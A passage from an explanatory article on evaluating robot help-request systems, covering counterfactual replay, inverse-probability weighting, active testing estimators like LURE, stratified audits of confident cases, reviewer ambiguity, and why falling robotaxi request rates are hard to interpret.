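The evidence for the larger area and lower workload is fairly strong. The differences in the number and success of alerts only just reached statistical significance, and the difference in recovery time could be due to chance. Participants didn't trust the robot significantly more with the learned policy. Most of them were novices. The team kept the policy fixed during the study, so nobody knows how it would change after another round of training on its own alerts.

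### The same moment with and without help

The reward rule credits the operator with any progress that follows an alert, including progress the robot would have made alone. To measure the effect of the help itself, Jiang and colleagues picked 40 robot states at random in a simulator and ran the robot twice from each, once with a human-style intervention and once without. The starting conditions were closely matched. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

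A log can't supply this comparison because, for each moment, it records what happened with help or without it, but not both. Comparing different moments can give the wrong answer, since robots usually get help when they are in trouble. Suppose a stuck robot would explore 2 square metres by itself and 10 with help, while a robot that isn't stuck explores 12. If operators help every stuck robot and no others, the log shows 10 square metres explored with help and 12 without it. Help seems to reduce the area explored by 2 square metres, although it adds 8 for each stuck robot.

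The replay is limited because its simulated operators responded at once and their waypoints came from a model fitted to the 27 participants in CSIRO's earlier tunnel study. A single average over 40 states also doesn't show when help does harm, as in the third tunnel of that study, where the robot did better alone.

### Which situations the training data must cover

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator to collect broader data before training. The agent, a small language model, carried out household tasks in a text-based world. A second network, the helper, decided at each step whether to call for help. That help came from a stronger model or a search program instead of a person.

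The researchers ran the training tasks many times and triggered help at random, at rates from 0 to 100%. From these runs, they estimated where each action leads with and without help. For every situation in the data, they then calculated whether help would raise the chance of success enough to justify using it. Finally, they trained the helper to reproduce those decisions.

On the harder tasks, the agent succeeded 30% of the time alone and 67.5% of the time with help at every step, which took an average of 7.8 calls per task. With the trained helper, it succeeded 62.5% of the time with an average of one call per task. Each success rate comes from only 40 test tasks, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

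Calling for help whenever a task looked difficult worked less well. Help would move the agent to an easier situation, which switched off the trigger, and the agent would soon be in trouble again. This rule succeeded on 42.5% of tasks with 1.8 calls per task, while random calls succeeded on 47.5% with 1.1. The difference is two tasks out of 40, so it doesn't prove that random calls are better, but the trigger had no visible advantage.

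Min and colleagues also tested how much of the data the helper needed. They trained one version on every situation in the random runs and another only on situations along the best path through each task, where every decision about help had been right. On training tasks whose best path led somewhere the random runs had never reached, and with a medium penalty for asking for help, the version trained on all the data succeeded 49% of the time and made 0.78 calls per task. The version trained on best paths succeeded 29% of the time and made 3.35 calls. Even on tasks that the data covered fully, the best-path version made 3.33 calls per task and succeeded 60% of the time, while the version trained on all the data made 0.92 calls and succeeded 63% of the time.

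A helper trained only on good paths, like a policy trained only on demonstrations, lacks examples of what follows a mistake. A log from a well-tuned trigger could have the same gap, because it contains few cases in which the robot asked too early, too late or not at all. In the study, random calls filled this gap and used only computing time. In a robot fleet, each random call would take up an operator's time, and withholding help at random could leave a robot with a problem it can't solve.

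## How can selection bias be measured and corrected?

The delivery fleet's log shows an error rate of 30% when the true rate is 2.45%, because the confidence trigger determined which cases were logged. Statisticians correct for uneven selection with *inverse-probability weighting*, which gives more weight to the kinds of case that seldom enter the data. A case that had a one in ten chance of reaching the log counts ten times.

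It takes only a few lines to show why this works. Number the encounters from 1 to N. Let eᵢ be 1 if the robot's own answer in encounter i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the encounter enters the log, which happens with probability pᵢ, and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted estimate of the error rate is

(1/N) Σ Zᵢeᵢ / pᵢ

The average value of Zᵢ is pᵢ, so the average value of Zᵢ/pᵢ is 1. Each term therefore equals eᵢ on average, and the sum equals the true error rate on average.

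Suppose another fleet has 1,000 encounters at building sites, half of which are logged, and 9,000 on open pavement, a tenth of which are logged. The log has 500 building-site encounters with 100 errors and 900 pavement encounters with 9 errors. The raw error rate is 109 in 1,400, or 7.8%. Weighting each logged encounter by the inverse of its logging rate, 2 for building sites and 10 for pavement, gives 100 × 2 + 9 × 10 = 290 errors in 10,000 encounters, or 2.9%. This estimate is correct if the logged encounters in each setting are typical of all encounters there.

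The engineer has to know p(x) to do this. If the engineer took the pavement probability to be 0.2 instead of 0.1, the nine errors would count as 45 instead of 90. Estimating p(x) requires a count of all encounters, including those without help, and the log doesn't contain that count. With that count, the engineer can train a model to predict which cases people see. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that this model is easy to test, because the company knows which cases were selected. The model can still miss reasons for selection that nobody recorded, such as the siren that only the operator heard.

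The probability also has to be above zero. If pᵢ is 0, Zᵢ is always 0, so the encounter adds nothing to the sum even if the robot was wrong. In the delivery fleet, every doubtful case has a probability of 1 and every confident case has 0. The weighted estimate is therefore 150 errors in 10,000 encounters, or 1.5%, which misses the 95 confident errors. Very small probabilities cause a different problem, because one logged error with a probability of 0.001 counts as 1,000 errors.

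### Probabilities set in advance

Engineers can avoid guessing p(x) by setting the probabilities before anyone collects a label. They then know exactly how skewed the sample is, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out about *importance-weighted active learning*. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford designed this method for cases that arrive in a stream (*Importance Weighted Active Learning*, 2008). In the main version, the program requests each label with a probability p equal to the disagreement among the remaining candidate rules, as DeSalvo and colleagues' budgeted method later did with several experts. Each label gets a weight of 1/p, and the program picks the rule with the lowest weighted error so far.

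The learner with four groups of points had too many labels from one small group. Weighting reduces the influence of those labels to match the group's true share of the data, so the learner picks the best boundary.

Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that if p never falls below some minimum, p_min, the weighted error of every candidate rule is close to its true error. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

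(√2 / p_min) × √((ln H + ln(2/δ)) / T)

where H is the number of rules and T the number of cases. With 100 rules, 10,000 cases and 95% certainty, this allows a gap of 4 percentage points if p_min is 1 and 41 points if it is 0.1. To get back to 4 points, the program would need a million cases.

The main version has no such minimum, and p is zero when all the remaining rules agree. Skipping these cases doesn't affect the choice between the rules, because each case would add the same loss to all of them. But if every remaining rule mistakes fresh concrete for dry pavement, the program never asks about fresh concrete, and its estimate of the error rate is too low.

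Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, adapted the weights to a pool of stored cases. Each case leaves the pool once it has a label, so the probabilities change from one pick to the next. Their estimator, LURE, averages the losses with these weights:

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M the number of cases the engineers can label, m the position of the pick and qₘ the probability of picking that case at position m. If every remaining case is equally likely to be picked each time, every weight is 1. For the first of 190 picks from a pool of 9,500, a case with ten times the average probability gets a weight of 0.12, and a case with a tenth of the average gets 9.8.

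LURE also requires every case in the pool to have some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking cases at random in a small share of rounds and using any other rule in the rest.

### Correct weights don't always train better networks

Weighting the data to remove the bias helped when Farquhar and colleagues fitted straight lines. Their active learner had picked unusual points, which pulled the line away from most of the data, and the weights brought it back. But when they trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, weighting made the networks slightly worse or made little difference.

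They attribute this to overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error underestimates its error on new examples. Active learning picks difficult examples, which makes the training error too high. The two distortions partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the network perform worse.

Later tests support the finding more clearly than the explanation. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, used networks that overfit less. If overfitting was the obstacle, the weights should have helped these networks, but they made almost no difference. The team suggests that the extra randomness from large weights cancelled the benefit of reducing bias. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether overfitting was the smaller of the two distortions in these networks,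 so the result doesn't rule out the original explanation.

Weights can also lose their effect during training, whatever the reason for using them. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights strongly affected networks early in training, but that after enough training the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explained this mathematically for networks that can separate their training examples perfectly. Weights determine which points a model favours when it can't fit them all, as with a straight line, but a network that can fit every point doesn't need this trade-off. Penalising large values inside the network restores some of the effect. A smaller repeat of the experiments,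 *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached much the same conclusions.

A robot company therefore has more reason to use weights for measuring errors than for training. Overfitting doesn't interfere when engineers evaluate a finished policy on cases it wasn't trained on, and Farquhar and colleagues expect their correction to usually help there.

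### Auditing the confident cases

Weighting can't recover cases that had no chance of being selected, so the company has to give them one. It can do this with an *audit sample*, drawn from the cases that robots handled alone. People check the recordings afterwards, so the review doesn't delay the robot or rush the reviewers.

Suppose the delivery company reviews a random 190 of its 9,500 confident cases each month. Each case has a 0.02 probability of being selected, so each reviewed case counts 50 times. The audit finds 1.9 errors on average, which scales up to 95. If it finds 2 in a given month, adding the 150 errors from the other 500 encounters gives a fleet-wide estimate of 150 + 2 × 50 = 250 errors in 10,000 encounters, or 2.5%, close to the true 2.45%.

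A single month's audit can be far off, though. For n reviews and an error rate of 1%, the standard error of the estimated number of confident errors is about

9,500 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / n)

which is 69 for 190 reviews. There is a 15% chance that the audit finds no errors at all. In that case, the engineer could say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.6%, which still allows 149 errors a month.

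With 1,900 reviews, the audit would find about 19 errors, and the chance of finding none would be negligible. The formula gives a standard error of 22, but the true value is just under 20 because the audit covers a fifth of the pool. At two minutes per review, the smaller audit takes a little over six hours a month and the larger one about 63. Ten small audits combined are about as precise as one large one, but only if the software stays the same for ten months.

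If the company samples encounters identified by the robot's software, it will miss any school bus the software never detected. It can avoid this by sampling random stretches of time or distance instead. It also has to choose the sample before the recordings are deleted. A robot could do this by picking stretches at random during the trip and keeping only those recordings.

### Reviewing more cases where errors are likely

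An audit is more precise if it concentrates on risky situations. Suppose 950 of the confident cases took place at tram tracks, schools and building sites, and these include 76 of the 95 errors. The other 19 errors are among the remaining 8,550 cases. The engineers draw a separate random sample from each group, or *stratum*, and scale up the number of errors found in each sample by its own factor.

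| How the company divides 190 reviews | Risky places | Elsewhere | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | About 19 | About 171 | 69 |
| In proportion to the number of cases | 19 | 171 | 67 |
| In proportion to cases × standard deviation | 74 | 116 | 48 |
| Only risky places | 190 | 0 | 19, but around 76 errors instead of 95 |

The third option is *Neyman allocation*, which gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of reviews. Here it is as precise as a simple random audit of about 390 cases. It depends on the spread of errors within each stratum, which the company would have to estimate from earlier audits. A bad estimate makes the audit less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every stratum gets some reviews. The last option misses 19 errors and wouldn't detect an increase in them, although it looks the most precise.

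Instead of strata, engineers could give each case its own selection probability and correct with LURE. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a second model to find questions the tested model was likely to get wrong. Their estimates typically had 25 to 50% less error than estimates from random samples of the same size. The method did badly in one case, and they traced this to many wrong labels in the dataset.

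Giving each case its own sampling probability is risky if the probabilities come from the robot's own confidence. Suppose a robot is so sure about fresh concrete that the case gets a hundredth of the average probability. If the case comes up early in the audit of 190, it adds nearly 5,000 errors to the estimate; otherwise it adds none. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, observed this kind of failure when they tested language models that write out full answers. LURE did no better than random sampling, because the second model often seemed sure about questions that the tested model was unsure about. They switched to strata and added a constant to the allocation so that even the easiest-looking stratum would always get some reviews. This method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling for the same precision.

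A further way to save reviews is to have a large offline model check all the recordings and use the audit to correct it. Suppose the model flags 100 of the 9,500 confident cases, and 80 of these are real errors. It has raised 20 false alarms and missed 15 errors. In a random audit of 190 cases, people would find 0.4 of the false alarms and 0.3 of the missed errors on average, so the corrected estimate averages

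100 + 50 × (0.3 − 0.4) = 95

with a standard error of about 42 instead of 69. A poor model makes matters worse. If it flagged 200 cases and only 60 were errors, the standard error would be about 93.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with LURE and includes a setting, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the model's predictions. When λ is zero, the predictions have no effect. The method was more accurate than plain LURE on regression and image tasks, and its confidence intervals become reliable as the number of labels grows. On the image tasks, random sampling was also more accurate than plain LURE. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies similar reasoning to robots, replacing the model's predictions with many simulated trials and the audit with a few real trials.

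### Recordings that don't settle the question

All these calculations assume that a reviewer can tell whether the robot was wrong, but sometimes a recording doesn't contain enough information. To check driving labels for *DriveDNA* (2026), an auditor watched 60 seconds of video for each of 240 cases, alongside the car's measurements. The auditor was unsure about 12 of them and agreed with 93% of the other labels. Agreement was lowest, at 84%, on whether the car was keeping a large distance from the one ahead, which is largely a matter of opinion.

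If reviewers were unsure about 5% of the 190 cases in the delivery company's audit, that would be about 10 cases. With 2 clear errors, the estimate would be 100 if all the unsure cases were fine and 600 if they were all errors, a much wider range than the standard error suggests. The reviewers for *nuReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset, removed cases that were still ambiguous after two experts had looked at them. Removing them makes sense for a training set but would bias an audit, because the robot probably makes more mistakes in ambiguous scenes than in clear ones. The auditors should report such cases separately.

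Reviewers' mistakes matter more when real errors are rare. If they wrongly fault the robot in 1% of the 9,405 cases it handled correctly, they add 94 false errors and almost double the estimate. A second review of every faulted case would remove many of these false errors and take little time, because few cases are faulted. It would not find errors the first reviewer missed, so the company should also recheck some of the cases that passed.

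Disagreement may also come from a vague question. For *PlanContext* (2026), three reviewers independently checked 500 driving scenes before agreeing on a joint verdict. They found the original "left" and "right" labels ambiguous because "left" could mean a turn, a lane change or a sharp bend, and only some lane changes had such a label. Reviewers of a delivery robot would have similar trouble with "Did the robot behave correctly?", but not with "Did a wheel leave the pavement?"

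### Estimates without an audit

If the company has no audit, it can still compare cases just below and just above the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, a robot asks for help at a confidence of 0.79 and acts alone at 0.81, but the two situations are probably much alike. If the trip goes wrong in 4% of cases just below the threshold and 12% of cases just above it, help prevents about 8 failures per 100 cases at the threshold. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) applies it to systems that pass cases to people.

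The comparison assumes that the robot's and the operator's average performance would each change smoothly across the threshold. Data can disprove this assumption but never fully confirm it, and it could easily fail on a robot. A robot that asks for help usually also stops, which may prevent an accident whatever the operator answers. A robot might also edge forward until its confidence rises above 0.8, so the cases just above the threshold would include many that began below it.

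Even when the assumption holds, the result applies only at the threshold and doesn't measure errors made at a confidence of 0.97. The method also requires an outcome that the company records whether or not the robot gets help. Palomba and colleagues knew the correct answer for every test case, whereas a robot company might have to use a cruder measure, such as whether the robot reached its destination. Their estimates were clear on artificial data but mostly not statistically significant on four real datasets, partly because few cases lie near a threshold.

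They also describe an easier situation, in which the system stores its own answer even when it defers. The company can then compare the robot's plan with the operator's answer for every escalated case, if it later learns which was right. If the delivery fleet's operators were right in all 500 cases, asking for help raised accuracy by 30 percentage points in those cases and by 1.5 points across all 10,000. Comparing them separately for each group can show who benefits. On chest X-rays, deferring to a person improved accuracy for male patients, but the improvement for female patients was not statistically significant.

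De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing labels where experts agree, which relies on a different assumption: that consistent decisions are correct. They did this for cases where a model's predicted chance of an investigation was below 5%, and in one version they used inverse-probability weights for the remaining cases. In a fleet with human-gated help, an engineer could similarly label the robot's action as correct wherever operators almost never step in.

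However, operators can all overlook the same mistake. Suppose robots make 1,000 deliveries to a building with two similar doors and choose the wrong one 60 times, but operators notice only 10. The chance of an intervention is 1%, so the rule would accept the robot's choice and label 50 wrong deliveries as correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be consistent because they share a misconception, and leave that problem to later work.

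An engineer can avoid such assumptions by calculating *worst-case bounds*. The delivery log has 150 errors, and between none and all of the other 9,500 cases could be errors, so the true rate is between 1.5% and 96.5%. These bounds require only that the labels in the log are right. Complaints can raise the lower bound. If customers report 20 confident errors that the company can confirm, there are at least 170 errors in total.

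Lowering the upper limit requires another assumption. If robots are wrong no more often when confident than when unsure, the true error rate is at most 30%. This assumption is plausible for the fleet as a whole, but not for every kind of scene. For example, a robot that always mistakes fresh concrete for pavement is wrong every time it is confident about fresh concrete.

### What a falling request rate can mean

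Robots may ask for help less often because they drive better, because engineers have changed the threshold so that it takes more doubt to trigger a request, or because they now work on easier routes. Suppose a fifth of the delivery fleet's encounters take place on difficult routes, where robots ask for help 21% of the time, compared with 1% elsewhere. The number of requests could then halve in three ways:

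| | Requests per 10,000 encounters | Request rate on difficult routes | Error rate in confident cases | Same, on difficult routes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 21% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Better driving | 250 | 10.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Looser threshold | 250 | 10.5% | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| Easier routes | 250 | 21% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

In the last row, the share of encounters on difficult routes has fallen from 20% to 7.5%, and the robots have not improved. The company could detect this from the request rate for each type of route, but it would need an audit to distinguish better driving from a looser threshold. The audit also has to measure errors separately for each type of route, because the overall error rate falls to about the same level with easier routes as with better driving.

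The company would need about 600 reviews from difficult routes before the change and 600 after it to show that the error rate there had fallen from 4% to 2%, so small audits would not be enough. An easier check is to run the old and new software on the same recordings, with the same threshold, and compare how often each version would ask for help. This removes the effect of the routes, although a recording can't show how the street would have responded to a different action. The company should also publish the threshold and the date of each change.

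Route choice has a large effect on the robotaxi business too. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* gives little weight to the writer's nearly flawless rides with Zoox and Tesla. This is because Zoox's free rides in San Francisco start at a storefront and end at one of about a dozen destinations chosen by the company, while Tesla covers much of the Bay Area but has safety drivers in its cars.

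Comparing companies is even harder. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla told a California regulator that its remote operators handle only unusual situations and that Waymo relies on more frequent guidance. Neither company gave Senator Markey's office a request rate that could be used to test this claim. Even with both rates, a reader would need to know how each company counts requests and whether the cars drove in similar conditions.
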